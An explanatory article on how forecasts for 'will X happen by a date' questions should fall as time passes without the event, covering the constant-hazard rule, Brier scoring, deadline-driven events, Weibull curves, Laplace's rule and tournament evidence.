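# Time decay of forecasts: lowering probabilities as a question's deadline nears

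## Why the passage of time lowers a forecast, and by how much

Time decay is the fall in a forecast's probability that comes only from time passing without the event. It affects questions about whether something will happen before a set date. Suppose that on 1 January a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the question "Will the prime minister leave office by 31 December?" At the end of June the prime minister is still in office, and there has been no relevant news. The 30% covered twelve months in which the prime minister could leave. Only six remain, so the forecast should be lower, at 16% by the usual rule.

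Such questions are common on forecasting platforms, websites where people publish probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcome is known. The *FAQ* of one such platform, Metaculus, lists "Will (event) X happen by (date) Y?" first among the usual question forms. The period between a question's opening and its deadline is the question window. Users can revise their forecasts at any time in the window, but many do not come back. A forecast left unchanged as time passes is a stale forecast.

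The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. For a set of forecasts, the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* averages these squares, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. Some sources instead add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) sums over the outcomes of a football match and then halves the total, which would equal the single squared gap if there were only two outcomes.

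### The constant-hazard rule

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 3% a month, a prime minister still in office on 1 November has a 3% chance of leaving in November. A forecast made in January should give a November departure less than a 3% chance, because the prime minister may leave before November.

The constant-hazard rule assumes that this rate stays the same throughout the window. If the monthly rate is h, the prime minister has a 1 − h chance of getting through each month and a (1 − h)^12 chance of lasting the year. A forecast of 30% puts the chance of lasting the year at 70%, so (1 − h)^12 = 0.7, which gives h = 0.029, or 2.9% a month. That is a little more than a twelfth of 30%, because the later months count only if the prime minister is still in office when they begin.

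After six quiet months, six remain. The chance of getting through them is (1 − h)^6, which is the square root of 0.7, or 0.837. The forecast is therefore 16%. The same steps work for any unit of time and any opening forecast. With p0 for the forecast at the opening and p(t) for the forecast at a later time t, if the event has not happened by then, the rule is:

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p0)^(time left ÷ whole window)

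For the 30% question this gives 16% after six months, 8.5% after nine and 2.9% after eleven. The last figure is the hazard rate for the one remaining month.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give the formula for a real question, whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They start from 66% with 182 days to go. The rule gives 42% halfway through and 16% with thirty days left. They call this updating "naïvely", which is fair, since the rule uses only the opening forecast and the time left.

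When news changes the forecast, the rule still applies but starts over. If a scandal at the end of June raises the forecast from 16% to 25%, then 25% becomes the new p0 and the remaining six months become the new window. After three months with no further news, the forecast should be 13%.

High forecasts fall more slowly than most people would guess. A 90% forecast for the year drops only to 68% after six months without the event, whereas cutting it in proportion to the time gone would give 45%. If each half of the year carries a 68% chance, the chance that the event happens in neither half is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%, which matches a 90% forecast for the year. A 45% chance in each half would give only 70% for the year.

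### When a straight line is good enough

The proportional cut, p0 × (time left ÷ whole window), is easier to calculate mentally, and it follows from the exact rule when p0 is small. Over a short period, the chance of the event is close to the hazard rate multiplied by the length of the period. The whole window counts as short in this sense if the event is unlikely to happen at any point in it, and half the window then carries about half the chance. This reasoning fails when the event is likely, because much of the chance in the later months belongs to cases in which the event would already have happened.

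The table compares the two for a twelve-month window, with the constant-hazard rule first and the straight line second.

| Opening forecast | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1% / 5.0% | 2.6% / 2.5% | 0.9% / 0.8% |
| 30% | 16.3% / 15.0% | 8.5% / 7.5% | 2.9% / 2.5% |
| 50% | 29.3% / 25.0% | 15.9% / 12.5% | 5.6% / 4.2% |
| 90% | 68.4% / 45.0% | 43.8% / 22.5% | 17.5% / 7.5% |

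The straight line is always too low between the opening and the deadline. Halfway through, the gap is roughly p0² ÷ 8 for small opening forecasts. The error stays under 1.5 percentage points for opening forecasts up to about 30%, a smaller difference than most forecasters could justify in their opening number. The straight line is a poor guide for opening forecasts above 50% and is badly wrong at 90%.

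Some people use it without that limit. *Decay Functions*, a post by the builder of an AI forecasting bot, equates a constant hazard with linear decay, so that a forecast loses roughly a quarter of its original probability after a quarter of the window. This makes little difference to a forecast of 20%, which falls to 15.0% after three months of a year, compared with 15.4% by the exact rule. But a forecast of 90% would fall to 67.5% when it should still be at 82%.

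### Why a forecast may fall every day

A forecast that falls day after day looks like a mistake. If the forecaster knows in January that the probability will probably be lower in June, it seems they should already give the lower one. Scott Alexander raised this worry in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) about a forecast on the war in Ukraine that had fallen almost every day. He wrote that if a stock fell for twenty days running, someone around day ten ought to notice and bet on a further fall, which would stop the decline.

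A reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, a post that took up Alexander's question, answered with an example in which someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day for ten days, and the question is whether a 0 will come up. Everyone knows that the hazard rate is exactly 10% a day. At the start, the right forecast is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. As long as no 0 appears, the right forecast falls every day, to 61%, 57%, 52%, 47%, 41%, 34%, 27%, 19%, 10% and finally 0%.

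The falling line omits the chance each day that a 0 comes up and the forecast jumps to 100%. On the first day, there is a 10% chance that the forecast rises 35 points, from 65% to 100%, and a 90% chance that it falls 3.9 points, to 61%. The expected change is zero, because a tenth of 35 and nine tenths of 3.9 are both 3.5. On the last day, the forecast is 10% and will either rise by 90 points or fall by 10, so the expected change is again zero.

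For the same reason, a trader can't expect to profit by betting on the decline. A contract that pays a dollar if a 0 appears is priced at 65 cents. A trader who sells it and buys it back the next day earns about 4 cents nine times out of ten and loses 35 cents the tenth time. Over many repetitions the trader makes nothing, even though the price is likely to fall on any given day.

The balance does not depend on the die. Today's forecast must equal the chance that the event happens tomorrow, plus the chance that it doesn't multiplied by the forecast that would then be right. In other words, today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Its expected change is zero, but moves in one direction can still be more common than moves in the other. Gregory Lewis made this point in the title of his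 May 2022 post, *Rational predictions often update predictably*.

The asymmetry is much greater on the prime minister question than with the die. A forecast of 30% over a year implies a hazard rate of about one in a thousand per day. The forecast should fall by 0.07 of a percentage point on a day when the event doesn't happen, which is too little for anyone to bother entering, and rise by 70 points on the rare day when it does.

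Financial prices can behave the same way. The reader who proposed the die also described a company whose shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200. The price might jump to about $170, then rise slowly towards $200 as the closing date nears, because each day leaves less time for the deal to collapse. If the deal collapses, the price drops back to about $100. The slow rise is predictable in that it happens on most days, but the risk of the drop offsets it.

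This does not prove that any particular falling forecast is rational. Alexander suggested that averaging old and new forecasts can also cause a decline. If many people once entered 80% and newcomers now enter 10%, the average will keep falling for days after the true probability has changed. Both causes can operate at once and both lower the forecast, but the size of the fall can help distinguish them. On a quiet question that opened at 30%, the constant-hazard rule allows a fall to 16% by midyear. A much faster fall needs some other cause, whether news, a change of mind or a lag in the averaging.

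### Which questions decay

Whether time alone moves a forecast depends on how the question uses dates.

For a question of the form "Will X happen by this date?", the forecast falls or stays level as time passes without X, whatever the pattern of the hazard rate. S(t) is the chance, judged when the question opens, that X has not happened by time t. If X has not happened by t, the chance that it still happens before the deadline D is 1 − S(D) ÷ S(t). S(t) never rises as t advances, so S(D) ÷ S(t) never falls, and the forecast never rises. A constant hazard rate gives the curve of the rule above, and other patterns change its shape, sometimes severely.

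Some questions of this type resolve Yes only if an event does not happen. Metaculus gives the example "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" The probability of Yes rises as months pass without a drop below 5%. By the same rule as before, the current probability of Yes is the opening probability raised to the power (time left ÷ whole window). An opening 80% becomes 89% halfway through.

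The passage of time alone does not lower the forecast for a question about what will be true on a particular date. "Will the governing party win the election on 5 November?" can resolve Yes only through that election, which is still ahead in October, just as it was in March. Polls and scandals may move the forecast a great deal before November, but a forecaster who has learned nothing new has no reason to lower it each month. The exception is when the absence of news is itself evidence, as when a candidate in trouble would have withdrawn by now.

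As time passes, the forecast for a question of the form "Will X happen before Y?" can rise, fall or stay the same. Suppose two party leaders might resign, and the question is whether the first will go before the second. If the first has a constant hazard rate of 2% a month and the second 1%, the first is twice as likely to go first. The forecast stays at 67% while both remain, because there is no fixed deadline. Now suppose the first leader is safe for six months, until a party congress, and then faces a hazard rate of 10% a month, while the second stays at 1%. The forecast starts at about 86%, because the second leader might go during those six months. If neither has gone by the congress, it has risen to about 91% without any news. The forecast that the second leader will go first falls from 14% to 9% over the same period. A forecaster has to consider both hazard rates, since lowering every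 forecast as time passes will make some of them less accurate.

For all three types of question, the forecaster can work out in advance what the forecast should be at each later moment if no further information arrives. These values form a prediction curve, which falls for "by a date" questions, stays flat for "on a date" questions, and can take many shapes for "X before Y" questions. If a platform collected curves instead of single numbers, its users would not have to return every few weeks to lower their forecasts by hand, and it could compare a forecast from January with one from May on equal terms. When news arrives, the forecaster enters a new number, and a new curve starts from there.

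By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it, and says it does this partly to reduce stale forecasts. This works well early in the window, because a 30% forecast should fall only to 27.5% over the first tenth of the year. The rule is less effective near the deadline. The same forecast should be at 6.9% with a fifth of the time left and at 3.5% with a tenth left, so a forecast left unchanged between those points can be twice as high as it should be by the time it lapses.

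### What a stale forecast costs

On platforms that score a forecast for every day it stands, leaving it unchanged can worsen the forecaster's average score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance on 1 January that the prime minister will leave office during the year, and the prime minister stays. If the forecaster never updates, the daily Brier score remains 0.09 all year. If the forecaster follows the constant-hazard rule, the score starts at 0.09, falls to 0.027 by the end of June and close to zero in December, and averages 0.033.

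If the prime minister does leave, the decayed forecast instead scores worse than the other one, because it was lower on every day after the first and therefore further from the truth. The difference is small if the departure comes early, when the two forecasts have hardly separated, and large if it comes late. The table gives average scores over the full year, counting each day after a departure as zero because nothing remained to forecast.

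| What happens | Chance on 1 January | 30% held all year | Decayed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No departure | 70% | 0.090 | 0.033 |
| Departure at the end of June | – | 0.245 | 0.294 |
| Departure on 31 December | – | 0.490 | 0.715 |
| Departure at any time (average) | 30% | 0.230 | 0.294 |
| All cases (average) | 100% | 0.132 | 0.111 |

The decayed forecast scores better overall. If the true chance on some day is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score for that day is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term does not depend on the forecast. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, and is zero only when q equals p. With a constant hazard rate, the true chance on any day the question is still open is the decayed value. A forecast left at 30% is nearly 14 points too high at the end of June and 27 points too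 high at the end of November. It does better in years when the prime minister leaves, but not by enough to make up for this error, because those years are the minority and most of the departures come before December.

Counting the days after the event as zero matters because averaging only over the days until a question resolves, as many platforms did, rewards bad forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this average, then in use on Good Judgment Open and several related platforms, is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score when they state their honest beliefs. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question runs for a year and ends in No. The first two weeks make up the entire score if the event happens, but only two weeks out of fifty-two if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore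 does best to enter 74% for the first two weeks and then drop to zero.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the same problem with the question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" That question can resolve early only as Yes, so an average that stopped at the resolution would give forecasters an incentive to start near 100% and come down later. Metaculus, which uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, assigns zeros from the resolution to the scheduled close and averages over the whole period. Each day's weight is then fixed in advance, as if the day were a separate question. On the prime minister question, the decayed forecast scores better than the stale one even under the flawed average, though by a smaller margin (0.199 against 0.210).

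The advantage of lowering the forecast over time depends on the hazard rate being roughly constant. Suppose instead that the prime minister could leave only on 31 December, when a coalition agreement expires, and that the chance of this was 30% all along. The true probability then stays at 30% until that day. Holding the forecast at 30% gives an expected score of 0.210, while lowering it every month gives a worse score of 0.237.

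## Events that do not come at a steady rate

### Deadlines that bind and dates that do not

The date a coalition agreement expires matters to everyone in the coalition, but most question deadlines matter to nobody involved. If a question writer picks 31 December because it is the end of the year, a prime minister under pressure won't resign any sooner because the question is about to close. There is then no reason to expect the hazard rate to change as the date nears, so the constant-hazard rule is a sensible start.

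The rule fails when the deadline binds the people who can make the event happen. For example, the US debt ceiling is a legal limit on government borrowing. If the Treasury reaches the limit and runs out of cash before politicians agree to raise the ceiling, the government defaults. Neither party wants to concede early, because a threat to hold out is most powerful just before the default. A deal to raise the ceiling is therefore a deadline-driven event, one that tends to happen just before a real deadline because the people involved wait for it.

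*Decay Functions* gives illustrative numbers for such a deal. Of the total chance over the year, 10% falls in the first eleven months, 35% in the final two weeks before the last day, and 55% on the last day. If a forecaster opens at 70%, the first eleven months account for 7 percentage points and the rest of the year for 63. The other 30 points are the chance of no deal. If eleven months pass without a deal, the 7 points drop out, and the right forecast is 63 out of the remaining 93, or 68%. The constant-hazard rule gives 10%. On the morning of the last day, the right forecast is still 56%, while the constant-hazard rule gives 0.3%.

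The division by 93 is easy to forget. The bot-builder describes the updated estimate as the part of the opening probability assigned to the time remaining, which would be 63% after eleven months and 38.5% on the last morning. Those figures are too low, because the months without a deal have ruled out an early one, making both a late deal and no deal more likely than they were in January. The bot's straight-line decay for constant hazards leaves out the same step.

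A question can also close before the deadline that forces the parties to act. If the question closes on 30 November and the default would come on 31 December, the same beliefs give an opening forecast of 7% instead of 70%. If there is still no deal, that forecast should fall to zero by the end of November, even though a deal in December remains likely.

Some binding deadlines can be extended, which weakens the incentive to wait. For example, eBay closed its online auctions at a fixed time, while Amazon extended an auction whenever a late bid came in. Roth and Ockenfels (2002) found that more than half of the eBay auctions in their sample drew bids in the last ten minutes, compared with 11% of the Amazon auctions. If negotiators can easily grant themselves another month, a forecaster should assign less probability to a deal on the final day and more to a postponement.

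### Bargaining against a clock

The laboratory evidence on deadlines began as a by-product of bargaining experiments, which the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* describe. Two people at separate computer terminals bargained over lottery tickets. Each ticket raised its holder's chance of winning a prize, and the two prizes could differ, for example $20 for one player and $5 for the other. The players could send each other proposals and almost any message that did not reveal who they were. A clock on the screen counted off a fixed period, and if time ran out, the game ended in disagreement.

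The experimenters wanted to know how the outcome changed when players knew each other's prizes. It changed a good deal. In one set of experiments, the share of pairs that failed to agree ranged from 8% to 33%, depending on who knew what. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker looked at when agreements were reached only after many such experiments. They reported in their 1988 paper on the deadline effect that agreements bunched near the end of the allotted time. This pattern varied far less across conditions than the terms of the deals did.

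A later experiment at Bilkent University varied the deadline, giving some pairs of students ten minutes to bargain and others ninety seconds. The students played department heads dividing a salary budget by on-screen chat, and they earned nothing from the bargaining if they failed to agree. One student in each pair had done better in a quiz and could point to an earlier two-to-one split in favour of the better performer, while the other could appeal to an equal split.

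When the time limit was ten minutes, 41% of the agreements came in the last minute. When it was ninety seconds, 73% came in the last nine seconds. The counts let us compare the results with what the constant-hazard rule would give for each group's overall rate of agreement.

| Deadline and time left | Pairs still bargaining | Share that went on to agree | Constant-hazard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes, at the start | 89 | 96% | 96% |
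| 10 minutes, 1 minute left | 39 | 90% | 27% |
| 10 minutes, 5 seconds left | 30 | 87% | 3% |
| 90 seconds, at the start | 70 | 69% | 69% |
| 90 seconds, 9 seconds left | 57 | 61% | 11% |
| 90 seconds, 5 seconds left | 46 | 52% | 6% |

The ninety-second group happens to follow almost the same path as the debt-ceiling example, from about 70% at the start to a little over 50% at the very end. The bot-builder guessed the split, but the guess isn't extreme.

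Among the pairs in the experiment that settled, those whose first proposals were further apart were more likely to settle in the last five seconds, so a wide early gap is a reason to expect any deal to come late. Pairs also failed to agree much more often under the shorter deadline, 31% of the time against 4.5%. Waiting for the deadline therefore risks ending with no deal, and a forecaster who expects a late deal should allow for that.

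Students with a few minutes and a small payment are in a very different situation from legislators, but the pattern also appears when more is at stake. In one sample of court cases, Williams (1983) found that 70% settled in the last thirty days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

### Hazards that fall, and events on a known date

Ceasefires follow the opposite pattern. One that collapses will most likely do so in the first days or weeks, while the two armies are still close together and neither trusts the other, so the forecast should drop quickly at first and then level off. In *Decay Functions*, a 40% chance of collapse within a year falls to 10% or lower after six months of calm, compared with 23% under the constant-hazard rule.

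The forecast here should depend on how long the ceasefire has held, not on how long the question has been open. If a ceasefire has already held for six months when a question about it opens, most of the steep part of the curve has passed, so the forecaster should start with a low probability and lower it slowly.

Other events can happen only, or mainly, on a date known in advance. For example, a government might use a military exercise as cover for an attack. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of an attack during the year, with 15 points of it in June, when the exercise takes place, and the other 5 spread evenly over the remaining months. If no attack happens, the forecast should fall only to 18% by the end of May, then to 3% by the end of June, and decline slowly after that. The constant-hazard rule gives 12% at the end of May, which is too low, and 11% at the end of June, which is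 too high.

The bot-builder left this type out of the bot, reasoning that an AI would overreact to events too easily. A human forecaster can also overreact, by removing the 15 points when the army has only rescheduled the exercise for September and the points should move with it.

When an event can happen only at scheduled votes, the forecast falls in steps. If a committee meets four times a year and has a 10% chance of cutting interest rates at each meeting, the forecast of a cut during the year starts at 34%. It stays level between meetings and drops to 27%, 19%, 10% and zero as each one passes without a cut. This is the constant-hazard rule applied to meetings instead of months. Forecasters can handle many questions that seem to need a special curve in the same way, by counting the remaining opportunities instead of the remaining days.

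### The Weibull curve

Where the hazard rises or falls smoothly, the standard tool is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out. It sets the hazard rate at time t to

h(t) = c × k × t^(k − 1)

The number c sets the overall level and k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant. It rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The total hazard up to time t is c × t^k, so the part of it that still lies ahead is 1 − (t ÷ D)^k, where D is the length of the window. Putting this in place of the share of time left gives the forecast:

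p(t) = 1 − (1 − p0)^(1 − (t ÷ D)^k)

The table shows the effect on an opening forecast of 30% for a year.

| Shape | After 6 months | After 9 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1/3 (falling hazard) | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| k = 1 (constant hazard) | 16.3% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| k = 3 (rising hazard) | 26.8% | 18.6% | 7.9% |
| k = 10 (steeply rising hazard) | 30.0% | 28.6% | 18.7% |

A rising hazard suits events that need a build-up. One example is whether India would have at least 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023. In May 2021 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that it had 160. India would first have to add about 40 more, so it would be more likely to reach 200 late in the window than early. A forecaster who opened at 5% at the end of 2022 and chose k = 3 would still be at 4.4% in the middle of 2023, compared with 2.5% under a constant hazard.

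Few people have a feel for k, but a forecaster can fix the curve by giving two forecasts, one for today and one for a later date that assumes nothing has happened by then. For the ceasefire, forecasts of 40% at the start and 10% after six months correspond to k = 1/3. That curve puts half of the year's risk of collapse in the first month, and a forecaster who thinks this is too much can raise the second forecast.

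The Weibull curve fits poorly when much of the probability falls on the final day. Setting k to about 32 reproduces the debt-ceiling forecast of 68% after eleven months, but the same curve gives 10% on the last morning, when the forecast should be 56%. For deadline-driven events, the bot-builder's method of assigning a lump of probability directly to the last day is better.

### When the rate itself is unknown

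The hazard across a group of ceasefires can fall even if no single ceasefire becomes safer, because the fragile ones tend to end first. If a single battle death counts as the end of a ceasefire, almost 70% of simple cessations of hostilities end within three months, compared with 50% of preliminary ceasefires and 30% of definitive ones. If there were a hundred of each and every kind kept its own rate, half of the three hundred would end in the first three months, 45% of the survivors in the next three, and 40% of the remainder in the three after that.

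A forecaster who doesn't know an event's hazard rate is in a similar position. Each month without the event makes high rates less plausible. The forecast therefore falls both because less time is left and because the rate is probably lower than the forecaster first thought.

The oldest formula for this is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in S of N trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (S + 1) ÷ (N + 2). For an event that has never happened, this is 1 ÷ (N + 2), or one in twelve after ten years without one. The rule follows from treating every chance per trial, from 0 to 1, as equally likely before the first trial.

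Laplace's rule counts trials, but time is not naturally divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists whose region has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%. The other counts ten trials of a year each and gets 48%. Their answers differ because they started from different assumptions. Before seeing any data, the first gave a decade without an earthquake a chance of one in two, and the second gave it one in eleven.

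Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on units by making the trials shorter and shorter. If an event has not happened in a time T, the chance that it happens in the next r becomes r ÷ (T + r). After ten years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next ten is 50%, whether one counts in days or decades.

This formula is useless at the start, because the forecast is 100% when no quiet time has passed. Laplace's original rule is hardly better, giving 50% for the first period. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives two absurd examples. The rule would have put the chance of nuclear war at 50% in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, and it would have given the same chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, would collapse in its first year. The post's remedy is to base the first-year chance on comparable cases, such as how often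 the two strongest powers have gone to war, and lower it as quiet years pass.

In continuous time the corrected rule is:

P = r ÷ (b + T + r)

The number b works like time that had passed without the event before the clock started. The rule treats the unknown hazard rate as exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 ÷ b, so the chance of getting through a period x without the event is b ÷ (b + x). Dividing the chance of lasting T + r by the chance of lasting T gives (b + T) ÷ (b + T + r), and P is 1 minus that.

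The first forecast sets b. If a forecaster gives 30% for the first year, 1 ÷ (b + 1) must equal 0.3, so b is 2.33 years. If a platform opens a new one-year question each year and the event still has not happened, the forecast should be 23% after one year, 12% after five and 7.5% after ten. A forecaster who knew that the rate was constant at 30% a year would enter 30% each time.

Within a single window, T + r is always the length of the whole window, so the forecast falls in proportion to the time left. This straight-line decline is only an approximation when the hazard is constant and known, but it is exact for this kind of unknown hazard. The difference is small for a forecast that starts at 30% and large for one that starts at 90%. After six months without the event, a forecaster who started at 90% and is sure of the rate should still be at 68%, but one who was guessing at the rate should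 be at 45%, because half a year without such a likely event is strong evidence that the guess was too high.

A quiet period should lower the estimated rate less when there is more other evidence about it. Sevilla and Erdil use the example of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. If a forecaster knows only that the last one was seven years ago, their rule gives a 52% chance of another in the next seven and a half years. After ten more quiet years, the chance for the following seven and a half years would fall to 31%. With a record of fourteen such earthquakes since 1906, the chance is 56%, and ten more quiet years would lower it only to 53%. A long record leaves little doubt about the rate, so the constant-hazard rule is then nearly correct.

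The forecaster also has to decide when the quiet time began. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting when the event first became a serious possibility, and averaging over several dates if none stands out. For a collapse of the Gherkin, the quiet time starts in 2003, because the building didn't exist before then. If the forecaster arrived at 30% partly because nothing had happened for a decade, b already includes that decade, so T should start from zero to avoid counting those years twice.

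### Choosing a shape

The bot in *Decay Functions* sorts questions by simple cues. It assigns a rising hazard to negotiations, a constant hazard to random processes, and a falling hazard to situations that have settled down. It also assigns a constant hazard to unclear cases, which the bot-builder considers the most conservative choice.

The constant-hazard rule is often a reasonable default, partly because changes in different risks can cancel out. Suppose a question asks whether an ageing president who is at war will leave office within eight years. The yearly risk of death starts at 2% and grows by a tenth each year, the risk of a coup over the war starts at 5% and falls to 1% after two years, and all other risks stay at 3%. The opening forecast is then 42%. If the president is still in office after four years, the detailed calculation and the constant-hazard rule both give 24%.

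Defaulting to a constant hazard is risky when a binding deadline might be involved. The expected Brier score squares the error, so large errors matter disproportionately. Assuming a constant hazard raises the expected score by only 0.016 on the ceasefire question after six months, and by less than 0.001 on the Indian warheads question at midyear. On the debt-ceiling question after eleven months, it adds 0.34, which is more than a forecaster's entire score from answering 50% on every question. Treating an ordinary question as deadline-driven adds just as much after eleven months, so always expecting a late rush isn't a safe alternative.

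A forecaster who can't tell which shape applies should average over the candidates, giving more weight to those that make the quiet months so far more likely. Suppose the opening forecast is 70%, and the talks are equally likely to follow the debt-ceiling pattern or a constant hazard. Eleven quiet months have a 93% chance under the first and a 33% chance under the second. They therefore raise the probability of the debt-ceiling pattern from 50% to 74%, and the forecast should be 52%. Even if the forecaster had initially given that pattern a probability of only 20%, the forecast after eleven months should be about 34%, more than three times what the constant-hazard rule gives.

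## What experiments, tournaments and markets show

### A letter in a desk and a bus before midnight

Few people can do even a simple version of these calculations without help. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and was equally likely to be in any of them. The students had to say how likely the letter was to be in the desk once one, four and seven drawers had turned out empty.

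The easiest solution is to imagine ten equally likely places for the letter, eight of them drawers in the desk and two somewhere else. After one drawer turns out to be empty, seven of the nine remaining places are in the desk, so the chance that the letter is in the desk is 78%. That chance falls to 67% after four empty drawers and 33% after seven. Over the same search, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 33%, because fewer places are left.

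A geneticist told Falk about experiencing both changes at once. He was expecting a call from his dean between 10 and 11 while inspecting flies, which he had to put to sleep one bottle at a time. As the hour went by, he rightly thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, but he also grew more nervous, with good reason, about starting another bottle.

The students also had a version about waiting for a bus, which is a true "by a date" question. There is a 60% chance that the buses are still running, and if they are, one is equally likely to come at any time between 11:30 and midnight. If no bus has come, the chance of one before midnight falls to 56% at 11:35, 43% at 11:45 and 20% at 11:55.

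Each of the 61 students answered one question about the overall chance and one about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Thirty-five saw that the overall chance falls, while 19 kept it constant. Only 12 saw both this and that the chance for the next step rises, and none of the 61 got the numbers right.

Two errors account for about two thirds of the answers. Some students never lowered the overall chance, and others took off a fixed 10 points for every empty drawer.

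| Empty drawers | Correct chance | Never lowered | 10 points off per drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | 33% | 80% | 10% |

Students who never lowered the probability treated it as a fixed property of the desk. One wrote that it "is 80%, and that's it!", and another compared the search to a lottery in which earlier tickets make no difference. Students who took off 10 points made the proportional cut, which is much too steep here. They forgot that each empty drawer makes all the remaining places more likely, including the other drawers. The two errors were about equally common, so the experiment isn't evidence that people always lower their forecasts too little.

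Falk and colleagues found that it helped to redraw the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. With this picture, 18 of 54 new students answered correctly. In a larger survey, 48 of 109 got the overall chance right. All 163 then failed the bus problem, which has the same solution.

These puzzles are a clean test of reasoning because the students had every number they needed and no news to distract them. But unlike regular forecasters, they had no practice and no scores to learn from.

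### Three months or six

The Good Judgment Project, a research team, won a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year it picked roughly the top 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions for two years running, so their success was not just luck.

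Barbara Mellers and others on the project tested whether forecasters paid attention to the length of the window by asking how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within either three months or six. Each forecaster was randomly assigned one window, so nobody saw both versions. The last column shows the six-month probability that a constant hazard would imply, given each group's three-month answer.

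| Forecasters | Three months | Six months | Constant hazard, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted the regular forecasters' result. He expected people to weigh the arguments for and against the regime's fall and report the balance, without considering how long the regime had to survive. This is called scope insensitivity. In an earlier example, people's answers hardly changed whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk.

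The regular forecasters' two answers are hard to defend together. They imply a 40% chance that the regime falls in the first three months but, if it survives those, less than a 2% chance that it falls in the next three. The superforecasters' answers imply 15% and then 11%, which could be exactly right if the danger was expected to ease a little. The 28% in the table is a benchmark rather than the correct answer.

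The Assad question was an extreme case. On the other questions that Mellers and her colleagues tried, regular forecasters gave some weight to the length of the window, but too little. In a class published by Edge (2015), Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Mellers, mentioned the same weakness in forecasts for six- and twelve-month windows.

This experiment compared different people on the same day and did not follow anyone through three quiet months. Still, it suggests that forecasters would lower their probabilities too little as time passed. Someone who gives 41% for six months and 40% for three has almost no reason to change the forecast at the halfway point, when the constant-hazard rule would put it at 23%. The superforecasters did much better, but the project had selected them for accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether paying attention to time made them accurate.

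### What the tournament taught, and how people updated

The project also taught some of its forecasters, chosen at random, to lower their estimates. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, by Moore, Swift and colleagues, reproduces the one-hour training module from the second season. According to the module, many of the best forecasters had already used its rules of thumb successfully in the first year.

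The module tells forecasters to adjust for time even when there is no news. It raises the question of whether a 50% forecast for twelve months should be halved for six months, but gives no formula. (With a constant hazard, the six-month forecast would be 29%.) Instead it shows three possible curves for a forecast that starts at 80%. One drops quickly because the best chance came early, one declines gradually, and one stays high until late in the window because the forces behind the event remain strong.

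One question from the first season had embarrassed forecasters who followed this advice. The question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by 31 December 2011. In the module's example, the chance is 20% for any five-month period, and the forecast should drop to perhaps 4% in the last three or four weeks, which agrees with the constant-hazard rule. Many of the best forecasters had lowered their forecasts in roughly this way when the captain of a Chinese fishing boat stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death in December. A forecast of 4% on that day had a Brier score of 0.92, compared with 0.64 for a forecast left at 20%.

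The module still calls lowering the forecast "the right thing", but advises caution about extreme forecasts when a junior officer or a fishing captain could trigger the event on impulse. It gives the same warning for events that institutions tend to leave until late, such as the renewal of Tunisia's state of emergency. Forecasters can safely go close to zero when too little time remains for the necessary steps, as with an election that nobody has begun to organise.

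The module argues for caution partly because an extreme forecast gains little if it is right and loses a lot if it is wrong. Moving from 10% to 1% improves the Brier score by 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.17 if it does. This asymmetry doesn't justify staying at 10% if the true chance is lower, and moving to 1% improves the expected score whenever the true chance is below about 5.5%. The better reason for caution is that a forecaster may have misjudged the hazard rate. One stabbing is weak evidence of that, because events with a 4% chance should happen once in every 25 cases.

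Most people in the tournament revised their forecasts too rarely to follow any decay curve. Moore and colleagues report an average of 1.4 forecasts per person on each question in the first season, 1.6 in the second and 2.3 in the third. Questions stayed open for an average of 114 days.

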